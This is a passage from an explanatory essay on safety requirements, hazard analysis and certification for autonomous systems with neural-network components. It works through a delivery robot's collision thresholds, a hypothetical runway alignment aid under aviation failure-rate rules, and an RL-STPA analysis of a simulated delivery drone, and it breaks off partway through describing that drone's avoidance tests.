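# From stakeholder expectations to safety requirements and hazard checks for learned autonomous systems

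## Expectations, requirements and hazards when part of the system is learned

An autonomous system is a machine that receives a goal from people and works out for itself how to reach it. Delivery drones, warehouse robots and driverless cars are examples. Many of them use a learned component, usually a neural network, for some of their perception or decision-making. The network's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming. A training procedure adjusted its numerical weights until its outputs fitted a large set of examples, or until it scored well through trial and error.

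Safety engineering developed around parts whose intended behaviour had been written down, and it has worked very well for them. For example, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, puts the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. Safety engineers work with requirements and hazard analyses. Requirements state what a system or part must do, precisely enough for someone to check. Engineers use hazard analyses to look for hazards, which are states of the system that lead to injury or damage if the surroundings are bad enough, and for the ways the system can get into them. Both requirements and hazard analyses assume that an engineer can say what each part is supposed to do, which is often the hardest thing to specify for a learned component.

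### From "it must not hit anything" to a formula

People who share a building with a delivery robot expect it not to hit anything. This is a stakeholder expectation, a wish stated in the words of the people affected by the system, and engineers cannot test it as it stands. *Technical Requirements Definition*, a section of NASA's systems engineering handbook, describes how engineers usually turn expectations into requirements. They write sentences with one "shall" each and record the reason for each one, first for the whole system and then for smaller and smaller parts of it. In the handbook's example, a requirement for the steering mechanism of a rocket engine to "provide vehicle control about the pitch and yaw axes" becomes, among other things, a requirement to swivel the engine by at most 9 degrees, give or take 0.1, at a rate of at most 5 degrees a second.

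For the robot, the first thing to settle is what counts as hitting. A person can walk into a robot that has stood still for a minute, and no controller can prevent that. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, therefore separated several meanings of "no collision" before they proved anything, and each meaning comes with its own distance. In their model the robot may speed up on a new course only while the nearest obstacle is farther away than a threshold. Otherwise it brakes or stays put. Under what they call passive safety, where the robot must never touch anything while it is itself moving, the threshold is

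v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking deceleration, A its maximum acceleration, V the top speed of any obstacle and ε the longest time the robot can take to react. The first term is the robot's braking distance. The second is the distance an obstacle can travel while the robot brakes from speed v. The rest accounts for the reaction delay, during which the robot may still be accelerating and the obstacle approaching.

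The example below is a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and reacts within 0.2 seconds. The people around it walk at up to 1.5 metres per second. For the last row, we also assume that they react within half a second and can slow down at 1.5 metres per second squared.

| Meaning of "no collision" | What the robot must ensure | What engineers assume about obstacles | Threshold |
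|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches a stationary obstacle | They never move | 0.94 m |
| Passive safety | It never touches anything while moving | A known top speed | 3.04 m |
| Passive friendly safety | As above, and it leaves others room to stop | A known top speed, weakest braking and slowest reaction | 4.54 m |

A fourth meaning, passive orientation safety, limits the robot's responsibility to the directions its sensors cover. Somebody has to choose among these meanings, and the choice can make the robot less useful. In a busy corridor, a robot that needs three metres from everyone who might walk towards it will spend much of its day standing still instead of delivering parcels. Mitsch and colleagues proved separately that their safe robots can still reach a goal. Halving the speed reduces the passive threshold to about 1.7 metres, so the engineers may prefer a slower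 robot.

The numbers also hold only under stated conditions. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, the distance rises from 3.04 metres to 5.56. Engineers call the conditions a system is designed to work under its operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from the car industry, where it covers environment, geography, time of day and features of the road or traffic, according to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024). For the robot, the domain might be dry floors, lit corridors and people on foot. The system requirement is then that, within this domain, the robot shall brake whenever a person is within 3.04 metres of it.

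How often the system may fail is a separate decision. The expectation allows no failures, but every system carries some risk, and the National Academies define safety as risk below a level that society tolerates in the given context, where risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Aviation rules tie the permitted frequency of a failure to its severity. Leahy and colleagues give the example of less than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Demonstrating that rate by driving, with 95 percent confidence, would take about three million hours without an accident, which is more than three years of driving day and night for a fleet of a hundred cars. During that time, the public would share the road with unverified cars. Engineers therefore break the rate down into requirements on the sensors, the controller and the brakes.

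Suppose the robot has the same target of one collision in a million hours and meets a person in its path ten times an hour. That allows one collision in ten million encounters. If a laser scanner misses a person in one encounter in ten thousand, and its misses are independent of the camera's, the network that reads the camera images can miss a person in at most one encounter in a thousand. The network's other errors increase the reported distance at which the robot must brake. If the network can place people up to 0.3 metres farther away than they are, the robot has to brake at a reported 3.34 metres. If it works at ten frames a second and misses a person in two consecutive frames, the reaction delay doubles and the threshold rises to 4.16 metres. The network therefore needs requirements on misses, distance error and delay, none of which can be derived from the original expectation alone.

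The last step is to write a property, a mathematical statement that a tool can check. Passive safety, for example, means that if the robot's speed is not zero, its distance to every obstacle is greater than zero. Engineers can also write a property for a small learned controller that receives distance and speed as numbers, for instance that at 1 metre per second every reported distance under 3.34 metres produces full braking. Tools such as NASA's FRET turn restricted English into formulas of this kind. But the camera network's input is a grid of pixel values, and nobody knows how to write down which grids contain a person; the National Academies make the same point about cars in images. Engineers can write a substitute, such as that changing the pixels by less than some small amount never changes the network's answer. However, a network can have that property at an image in which it has missed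 a person, in which case it also misses the person after any such small change.

### Validation and verification

All these steps involve both validation and verification, which people often confuse. Validation checks whether the requirements capture what the stakeholders wanted, while verification checks whether the system meets those requirements. The National Academies describe the difference as building the right system versus building the system correctly.

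A robot that always keeps to the 3.04-metre threshold passes verification, but it can still be moving when it hits a child who is running down the corridor at 3 metres per second. At her speed, the passive threshold is 5.14 metres. Tests written from the requirement will not catch the mistake, because whoever writes them will also assume a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. Only someone who goes back to the corridor or the parents will notice it. The NASA handbook therefore has engineers validate requirements before any design begins. Reviewers check whether the statements are properly written, technically correct and free of redundancy, whether they satisfy the stakeholders, and whether anyone can build and later verify what they describe. The handbook also calls a thorough understanding of stakeholders' expectations the foundation of all the other NASA systems engineering work.

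Turning expectations into requirements is harder for autonomous machines than for rocket engines, because much of what people expect is reasonable behaviour. Leahy and colleagues observe that what is obviously reasonable to a human in a given situation is very difficult to set out as requirements, and that the stakeholders now include bystanders and regulators as well as users. Even a simple rule, such as stopping at least ten feet from a pedestrian, is difficult to verify. The system must perceive the pedestrian, decide to stop and carry out the stop. Engineers may be able to verify each step in its own terms and still lack an argument that the steps together satisfy the rule.

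### Three ways to look for hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis, the analyst lists the robot's components, asks how each can fail and traces the effect of each failure on the whole machine. For example, a brake relay that sticks open prevents the robot from stopping, and a bumper switch that sticks closed prevents it from starting. Analysts usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and the chance of noticing it in time, and address those with the worst scores first.

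In fault tree analysis, the analyst writes an accident, such as "robot strikes a person", at the top and the events that could cause it below, joined by OR gates where one event is enough and AND gates where several must coincide. The calculation above, in which the scanner misses one person in ten thousand and the camera network one in a thousand, describes an AND gate, and multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. A person lying on the floor is below the beam of a scanner mounted at knee height, and their posture may also be rare in the camera network's training images. If both sensors miss people in cases like this, and such cases make up one encounter in a hundred thousand, the robot collides about a hundred times as often as the target allows.

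The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, comes from the chemical industry. A team applies a fixed list of guide words (no, more, less, late, other than) to each flow in the design, such as a liquid in a plant or a signal in the robot. For "distance to the nearest person", *no* means the network fails to report a person, *more* means the reported distance is too great, *late* means a correct report arrives after the braking point, and *other than* means the network reports a person as a cardboard box. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), an article on the Academies' study, mentions a factory example of this last error, in which a robot mistakes a worker for an object to be moved.

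All three methods are difficult to apply to a neural network. Failure mode and effects analysis examines how each part could fail to perform its function, but a network's millions of weights have no individual functions. The National Academies consider it impossible at present to inspect the inside of a large network for errors or for gaps in what it has learned. A fault tree needs a probability for each basic event, but a network's measured error rate is an average over the images used to test it. The error rate for the person on the floor may be close to one. HAZOP works best because the team analyzes the network's outputs and can identify the unreported person as a possible deviation without knowing how the network works internally. However, the guide words do not reveal which images cause that deviation.

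A robot can also cause harm without any part failing. Its camera can be clean, its processor sound and its software unchanged since release, and it can still drive into someone because its network is not good enough at detecting people lying down. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 addresses harm that occurs when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, also does not assume that a part has failed.

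### Training data as an unwritten specification

Ordinary safety-critical software comes with a written specification. In aviation, the standard requires that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each line of code back to a requirement, so reviewers can remove code that no requirement calls for. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, describes how this practice breaks down when engineers train a component instead. If a programmer writes the robot's braking rule, engineers can trace the line of code that makes it brake below 3.34 metres to its requirement. Training, however, adjusts all of a network's weights together to lower the total error over all the examples. No weight belongs to any one requirement, so engineers cannot use tracing to show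 that the network implements everything they asked for, or that it does nothing else.

For a learned component, the training data take the place of the specification. In the survey's runway example, no text or model could define every way a runway may look across sensors, weather and light, so developers collect millions of images, "betting" that the examples will complete the requirement. The National Academies say that the set of training examples is the specification, and that it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on the assumption that the network is smooth, meaning that for an input between two training examples it gives an answer between theirs. If every person in the robot's training images is standing, the data in effect specify that people stand, though no one decided this or wrote it down. The data can also specify too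 much, as when a system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

The Academies' committee wants engineers to write down at least part of this. In the scenario-driven approach it favours, engineers divide the operational domain into a catalogue of scenarios. For each scenario and each learned component, they specify how much data to collect and how it must vary, which for the robot would include posture, clothing, lighting and distance. They can then plot accuracy against the amount of data and estimate how much more they would need to reach a given accuracy. A separate team specifies and collects its own test data, so that one group's blind spots do not affect both the training and the test data.

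This is an improvement, because a reviewer can ask why the list of postures omits lying down, but the specification is still incomplete. The committee concedes that the approach assumes the data vary in every way that will matter in use, and that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. Each component should also have a detector for novel inputs. Engineers want examples of such inputs to train the detector, but they would rather use any they collect to train the component itself.

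### What proof, testing and monitoring can each show

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system has a property in every case the property covers. Mitsch and colleagues left speed, braking and delay as symbols, so their theorems hold for all values of them and for infinitely many possible runs, which no test programme could match. When a proof attempt fails, verification tools can often produce a counterexample, a specific input or run that breaks the property. However, the proof applies only to the model and, as Mitsch and colleagues say, cannot show whether the model is realistic. For example, a theorem that assumes obstacles move no faster than 1.5 metres per second does not cover a child running faster than that.

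The size of learned components also makes them hard to verify. According to the National Academies, researchers benchmark the leading tools for verifying neural networks on small image collections. The National Academies judge the methods "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models and conclude that verification of a vision component has to rely on testing.

Tests on the real system or a simulation can reveal errors but cannot prove there are none. They can also put an upper limit on the error rate. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the robot's network overlooks fewer than one person in a thousand takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. This is feasible, provided the encounters resemble those the robot will have at work. Showing with the same confidence that scanner and camera together miss fewer than one in ten million would take thirty million encounters. In practice,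 the engineers will test each sensor separately and argue that their failures are independent, and this argument will be the weakest part of the safety case.

Runtime monitoring checks the system while it operates. A monitor can compare the robot's actual braking with the value of b in the proof and raise an alarm when they differ, which helps check whether the theorem still applies to the physical machine. It covers only what happens during operation, as it happens. Leahy and colleagues point out that when a vehicle no longer slows as fast as it should, the monitor alone does not determine whether to brake earlier, stop altogether or keep to less hazardous conditions. Engineers have to design and verify that fallback too. Some monitors are also learned. If the robot uses its camera to judge whether the corridor is bright enough, the check on whether it is still within its operational design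 domain will sometimes be wrong, quite possibly in the same dim light that makes its detection of people least reliable.

### How wide the gap is

The most quoted passage in the National Academies report compares the 97.0 percent accuracy of the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers commonly expect of a system. The committee says existing machine learning methods alone cannot close this gap. Its general conclusion is probably right, but the two figures measure different things. The ImageNet figure reflects wrong labels per photograph, including many that would harm nobody, while the safety target applies to a whole system with its safeguards in place. In the example robot, the camera network had to detect only 999 of every 1,000 people because a second sensor covered the rest.

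Thomas Dietterich, a committee member whom Frueh quotes, explains the difference better. He says machine learning researchers have mostly cared about average accuracy and safety engineers about the worst case, especially where a person might be in the way. Training that minimises average error will give up accuracy on rare situations, such as a person on the floor, to gain it on common ones.

The committee therefore puts much of its hope in the system around the network: a second kind of sensor, guardrails that override a bad output, and components that report how uncertain they are, so that the robot can slow down and look again when uncertainty is high. But redundant sensors help only to the extent that they fail on different occasions, and engineers have to calibrate a network's stated uncertainty on data that resemble what it will meet in service. The report describes the state of knowledge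 at the end of 2024. In March 2026, the New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, still described integrating machine learning into safety-critical applications as difficult or impossible, and expected this to keep limiting what the technology contributes.

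## A runway alignment aid assessed by aviation rules

Aviation engineers have a standard procedure for working out how often each aircraft function may fail. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a neural network that helps steer an aircraft towards the middle of the runway after touchdown. The aircraft system is hypothetical. A team mostly from GE Aerospace wrote the study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the US Department of Transportation published it in July 2026, but it is not FAA policy. The team had already tried its method on a function whose failure would have minor consequences, and wanted a case in which failure could kill people.

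### How the system steers

An aid like this could serve as a backup if the pilots pass out, as they did on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, photograph the runway. Each camera feeds its own runway perception subsystem, which consists of an input filter and a trained network. The filter discards images unlike those in the training data. From each remaining image, the network estimates how far the aircraft is to the side of the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. The flight management system uses the three pairs of estimates to determine a correction and sends commands to the autopilot. In one version a human can override the autopilot, and in the other nobody supervises it.

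The network itself is real, and its developers trained it on 179,327 images from a flight simulator, taken from the right wing of a Cessna Caravan moving along a single runway in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under cloud. On 26,396 test images, its mean squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions but 15.7 at night. A network trained only on night images did even worse at night, at 21.6. These figures combine errors in distance and angle and average them over all the images, so they don't show how often the network is dangerously wrong.

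### From a function to a failure rate

In a functional hazard assessment, analysts list the functions a system provides. For each function, they ask what happens if the aircraft loses it and what happens if it goes wrong without anyone noticing. They repeat both questions for every phase of flight, from standing at the gate to landing, because a failure that is harmless in one phase can be deadly in another. Each answer describes a failure condition, meaning a failure together with its effect on the aircraft, crew and passengers. They assign each condition to a class, which determines how rare the condition must be and how rigorously engineers must develop the parts that could cause it.

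| Class | Effect | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, well within the crew's abilities | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, or a crew less able to cope | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

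These rates come from regulators' guidance for large airliners, and the FAA accepts higher rates for some small aircraft. The design assurance level (the "DAL" in the study's title) is needed because engineers cannot look up a failure rate for a programming mistake. Unlike wear in a pump, the mistake is present from the first day, and it causes problems whenever certain inputs trigger it. Engineers control such mistakes through reviews, tests and independent checks, which become stricter from level D to level A.

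Some of these checks lose their value when the software is a neural network. For conventional software, testers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100 percent coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all of its neurons to some degree. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would all have to certify such systems.

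The runway aid provides lateral steering. Paul and colleagues concluded that either losing this function or steering wrongly would prevent a safe landing, so they classed both failures as catastrophic, which puts the system at level A. However, they had assumed level A from the start to make the case demanding, and their justification for the catastrophic class mostly restates the effect. A real assessment would need to show at what speeds a steering error takes the aircraft off the runway and how often a pilot could correct it in time.

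### One branch in numbers

The study contains no failure rates, but an example shows what the branch for incorrect steering would require. Suppose every flight lasts two hours and ends in one landing. A limit of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours then allows two per billion landings. If the engineers reserve half of this for faults in the flight management system, the autopilot, and the rudder and wheel controls, misleading data from the cameras and networks can cause at most one catastrophic error per billion landings.

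If the aircraft had only one camera and one network, the engineers would need three billion landings without a dangerous error to demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence. The world's airlines make about 40 million flights a year, so this would take all of them about 75 years. A thousand simulators, each taking thirty seconds a landing, could finish in about three years, but the result would hold only for simulated runways. If real rain or tyre marks cause a dangerous error in one landing in a million, and the simulator does not reproduce them, the true rate is a thousand times the limit. The engineers would also have to start again whenever they retrained the network.

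By comparison, the existing test set of 26,396 images covers only about seven hours at one image a second. Even if no image had produced a dangerous error, the result would be compatible with a rate of one such error every two and a half hours.

With three cameras, each network can be much less reliable. Suppose the flight management system uses the middle of the three values, which can be wrong only if at least two networks are wrong in the same landing. If each network is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least two are wrong is about 3p², because there are three pairs. Setting 3p² to one in a billion gives a p of about 0.000018, or one landing in 55,000. About 164,000 landings without an error would demonstrate that error rate, which is feasible in a simulator.

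The saving depends almost entirely on the three networks making errors independently. If one in a hundred of a network's errors affects all three at once, the aircraft receives misleading data about 180 times as often as the limit allows. Shared errors are likely, since all three cameras see the same runway in the same light. Paul and colleagues also consider only one trained network, and copies of it behind all three cameras would share its blind spots. They list as an open question how to quantify a network's failure probability, as engineers do for conventional sensors. Nobody can complete this branch for the real design without that number.

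### Failures that come from learning

Paul and colleagues traced the two steering failures to the perception subsystems and then to the networks. The aircraft loses its steering if all three subsystems stop supplying data, and steers wrongly if their combined data are misleading. The table shows how each failure can begin in a network and what the team wrote in response.

| What happens in the network | Result for the perception subsystems | Effect on the aircraft | Requirement written in response |
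|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, tilt or stretching absent from the training data produces a wrong estimate | Misleading data | Incorrect steering | Add such variations to the training data |
| A normal image that the network has never seen produces a wrong estimate | Misleading data | Incorrect steering | Announce a failure when all three subsystems disagree |
| A recalibrated sensor or new processor changes the images, and the filter rejects them | No data | Loss of steering | None |

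The second row is unusual for a hazard assessment because nothing has broken. Any trained network will sometimes be wrong about a new image, and Paul and colleagues call this "acceptable" behaviour for the network taken alone. But they count it as a failure condition whenever it can contribute to a failure higher up in the system. This rule is sensible because without it the assessment would leave out crashes in which every component worked as its developers expected.

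For the first row, the team required data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of images, such as tilted or blurred ones, to the training set. The copies must cover "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that could change the network's estimates in foreseeable conditions. "Non-adversarial" excludes images that someone has manipulated to fool the network. The requirement is easy to trace to its hazard, in which a network that has not learned to handle a tilted image reports the wrong heading and the autopilot steers off the centreline. But the requirement constrains only the training data, so a network trained on thousands of tilted images can still misread a new one. "All known" also leaves out any variation the engineers have not thought of. Paul and colleagues say that judging the quality of this requirement was outside the scope of their work.

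They addressed the second row outside the network. A perception subsystem has no information about runways beyond its training data, so it cannot detect that its output for a new image is wrong. The flight management system can at least compare three outputs. It "shall announce a lateral position determination failure" if the values from all three inputs "disagree for 10 consecutive cycles".

This catches an error only if the three subsystems give three different answers. If two networks make the same mistake, they outvote the correct one and no announcement follows. The requirement also does not specify how large a difference counts as disagreement or how long a cycle lasts. An aircraft rolling at 40 metres per second with its heading three degrees off drifts about two metres sideways every second. At ten cycles a second, the announcement comes after about two metres of drift. At one cycle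 a second, the rate at which the simulator recorded the training images, it comes after about twenty metres, when the aircraft has already left a 30-metre-wide runway.

It is also unclear who would act on the announcement. In the version without a supervisor, nobody would hear it, and no requirement specifies what the flight management system should do next. In the other version, a pilot has a few seconds to understand the alert and take over. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warned in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that alerts, override and training all have to work.

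The third row has no response. If the filters reject the images from all three cameras, there are no values to compare, so the announcement requirement does not apply. A stricter filter would make this more likely. It would turn some misleading estimates into missing ones, and the team classed both as catastrophic. The filter therefore makes the aircraft safer only if there is another way to steer.

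### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Paul and colleagues organised their safety case around the Overarching Properties, which came out of an FAA initiative launched in 2016. The aim was to find a minimum set of properties such that a product possessing all of them could be certified. The initiative settled on three:

- Intent: the defined behaviour, meaning the written requirements, is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
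- Correctness: the implementation is correct with respect to the defined behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Intent corresponds to validation and correctness to verification. Innocuity covers any system behavior that was not requested. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls the properties "too abstract" to be a complete means of compliance and says engineers should refine them. Paul and colleagues did so by listing, for each property, premises that a project must support with evidence.

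Their premises for intent are that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, and that the training data suits the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, because the network learns its detailed behaviour from that data. The sample requirements do not meet this standard. The requirement for the perception subsystem is that it "shall compute the angle between the aircraft centerline and the runway centerline" both on approach and while landing. This leaves out the sideways distance from the runway centerline, which the flight management system also needs. An aircraft can point straight down the runway while rolling along its edge. The requirement also sets no limit on error, and it covers the approach, when the aircraft is still in the air, although the training images come from an aircraft moving along the runway.

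The team offers these requirements as examples, and a real project would write many more. Still, checking the intent premises is supposed to expose gaps like these. A better requirement might be that each subsystem shall report distance to within one metre and heading to within one degree on the runways and in the light and weather of its operational domain, with errors beyond either limit lasting more than half a second in at most one landing in 55,000. The limits of one metre, one degree and half a second are only illustrative. Engineers would derive the real ones from the runway's width and the steering's response, as they derived the network's permitted distance error from the delivery robot's braking threshold.

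To support correctness, development and testing of the network are logically separate activities. Each uses its own data, so neither can be fitted to the other's images. The testers examine the network after training and again after installation on the aircraft's computer, which guards against errors that appear only when the network moves to different hardware. This arrangement is sound, but the sample requirements contain no error limit, so the testers would have no basis for passing or failing the network on its night-time results.

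Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can identify which part of a network is unrequired. Paul and colleagues therefore start from the possible harm. Engineers list every behaviour of the component that could contribute to an unacceptable impact, then write a requirement to guard against each one, either for the component or for the equipment that receives its output. If the list is complete and the requirements work, no part of the network, required or not, can cause unacceptable harm.

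The logic is valid, but it makes innocuity depend on the completeness of the list. Innocuity is supposed to cover behaviour that nobody anticipated, yet engineers can list only what they have anticipated. Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for systems in real-world environments, and they describe their own list as a sample. Even that sample includes the rejected images, for which they wrote no requirement. So they have not shown that the runway aid has any of the three properties, and they do not claim to have gathered the evidence. Their more useful contribution is to let engineers address a network's failures through requirements on other equipment. A comparison of three numbers in the flight management system is conventional software, which engineers already know how to verify.

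### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA has concentrated on how developers produce the network, an approach it calls learning assurance. It defines this as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new inputs and withstand disturbances.

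Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what this involves. Developers set quality requirements for their data and check that the data meet them. They choose performance measures and test the network on independent data that reflect operational conditions. They record how they produced each version of the network, and show that moving it to the aircraft's computer has not degraded it. For the runway aid, this would mean setting the error limits missing from the sample requirements and collecting images from more than one runway.

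EASA also asks for quantified generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Such a bound would help with the missing failure probability, but it usually applies to average performance over the whole operational domain, so a network could stay within it and still fail whenever low sun reflects off a wet runway. Even with a bound, EASA will not initially accept learned components at levels A or B, which rules out the runway aid.

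Formal verification could supply some of the evidence for robustness. In the ForMuLA project, EASA and Collins Aerospace (2023) applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. They showed that these methods can help check whether such a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. A comparable property for the runway network would be that small changes in brightness never move the estimated heading by more than one degree. Unlike the requirement on training data, this would constrain what the network does. However, an error in the bearing estimates does not immediately endanger a flight, because maintenance crews use them on the ground. The project also concluded that the tools still need to scale to larger networks. The developers of the runway network shrank its images to 8 by 16 grey values so that they could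 use a verification tool on it. In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a 2026 conference keynote from Collins Aerospace, Kirov still expects formal methods to play a large role in putting machine learning on aircraft.

The European guidance is also changing. The current version covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. In June, EASA (2026) opened for comment a proposed third issue that would extend the guidance to systems that operate without a person present, and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had yet to respond to comments on those rules and would follow with a second proposal for particular areas of aviation.

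The FAA has proceeded application by application. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. This is a level D function, and the pilot makes the decision. The agency also focuses more on the finished network than on the process that produced it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics, such as expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The Overarching Properties fit this approach well because they also describe the product.

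### The joint standard

Manufacturers want to certify an aircraft once and sell it on both sides of the Atlantic. They can do this for conventional software because the FAA and EASA accept the same standard. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on an equivalent for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. It adds a development cycle for the learned component to the existing ones for systems, software and hardware, and covers data, training, verification and installation.

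The committee has repeatedly missed its target dates. In mid-2025 the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave the end of that year as the target for publication. A draft went out for public comment that August, and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from the same month gave June 2026. As of October 2026 the standard is still a draft. EUROCAE now aims to publish it on 31 December 2026, and the supporting information and use cases in June 2027.

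Publishing the standard may not settle how to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on development processes, while EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its own rulemaking. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The manufacturer of a level A runway aid would still have to negotiate its means of compliance with each regulator.

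## A delivery drone that learned to avoid trees

Paul and colleagues took one function, steering after touchdown, and asked what happens if the aircraft loses it or it malfunctions. A delivery drone that has learned to pass too close to trees can hit one even when all its functions work. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA with cases like this in mind. It treats accidents as the result of inadequate control.

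The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which no component failed. The touchdown sensors produced false signals as the spacecraft's legs unfolded. This was normal behaviour, but nobody had included it in the software requirements, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

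In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to a drone that learned to fly by reinforcement learning (trial and error). The US Army funded the work. The drone exists only in simulation, and the team modelled it on the Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized research quadcopter. The simulated drone takes off from a pad, crosses open air and then a forest, and delivers a package. Its sensors are a laser scanner (LiDAR), satellite positioning and a unit that measures the drone's motion.

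### From losses to a distance of 25 centimetres

STPA begins with losses, the outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept. For the drone these are death or injury of a person, damage to property, damage to the drone and failure of the mission. The analyst then looks for hazards, which must be states of the whole system. Senczyszyn and colleagues named three: the drone comes closer to an obstacle than a minimum separation, it fails to reach its destination, or it fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. "The drone is in the air" is not a hazard, because the drone must fly to do its job. Nor is "a motor fails", which is a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who write causes into their hazards easily overlook less obvious causes.

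Inverting a hazard gives a system-level constraint. In this case, the drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from any obstacle it encounters. A second constraint requires the drone to detect any violation of the first and act to prevent a collision. The team listed no constraints for the other two hazards.

The 0.25-metre figure was one of the mission's operating requirements, along with a top speed of 15 metres per second and delivery within 0.5 metres of the target. The team did not derive it from the drone's speed and reactions, unlike Mitsch and colleagues, who derived the ground robot's threshold that way. At top speed the drone covers 0.25 metres in 17 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time to detect a violation and act on it. The constraint also treats all obstacles alike, although a hiker would expect the drone to stay more than 0.25 metres away. The description of the underlying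 hazard includes features of the environment and other aircraft but not people, even though injury to a person is first in the list of losses.

### Four ways to avoid a tree badly

The next step is to draw a control structure, a diagram of what controls what. Each controller sends commands, called control actions, to the process it controls and receives feedback from it. It has a process model, its current picture of that process, such as "the path ahead is clear". In a conventional drone, an operator might send a destination to a route planner. The planner would send a course to a flight controller, which would set the speed of the motors, and sensors would send feedback to all three controllers.

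The analyst checks every command in the diagram for situations in which it leads to a hazard. The controller may fail to give the command, or give it when it should not. It may also give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or continue too long. Each such case is an unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas want analysts to record the controller, type, command, context and hazard for each one. The context is essential because automatic braking, which is necessary when an aircraft lands, is dangerous when it takes off.

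Senczyszyn and colleagues treated "obstacle avoidance" as one command and identified four unsafe control actions:

- The drone takes no avoiding action as it approaches an obstacle.
- It takes avoiding action when there is no obstacle.
- It takes avoiding action too late to pass safely.
- It takes avoiding action too weakly to keep a safe distance.

They linked unnecessary avoidance to the hazard of an excessive manoeuvre and the other unsafe actions to the loss of separation. They filed weak avoidance under "stopped too soon, applied too long", but Leveson and Thomas count a command of the wrong strength as one given unsafely. The list therefore contains no action that concerns duration, such as turning back towards the target before the drone has cleared the trunk. It also omits avoidance in the wrong direction, where the drone swerves away from one tree and into the next.

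In the last step, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a correct command might have no effect. The controller may have broken down, its rules may be wrong, another controller may have sent it a bad command, or its process model may not match reality. Leveson and Thomas describe a controller that brakes an aircraft automatically after landing. While the anti-skid system is working, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero. The controller then registers the aircraft as stationary and does not brake. Engineers can turn this scenario into a requirement, such as that a momentary zero in wheel speed shall not count as a stop.

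### One network in place of a control structure

A single network, called the policy, turns the simulated drone's sensor readings into actions, so there is no separate planner or avoidance module to put in a diagram. The team trained the policy end to end, on the whole mission at once, for 20 million time steps. They used proximal policy optimisation, a common training method in which one network chooses actions and another evaluates them. A single reward function covered everything they wanted from the drone. In their view, applying ordinary STPA to such a policy would mean examining all its possible states and actions together, which soon becomes intractable. They therefore changed STPA in three places.

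They replaced the control structure with the phases of the mission. They identified three phases from recordings of successful flights: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They then tested the trained network on each one separately. In the avoidance test, the drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach a point equally far beyond it. A penalty measures how badly the drone violates the required separation from the tree, rising from zero at 0.25 metres to five at contact.

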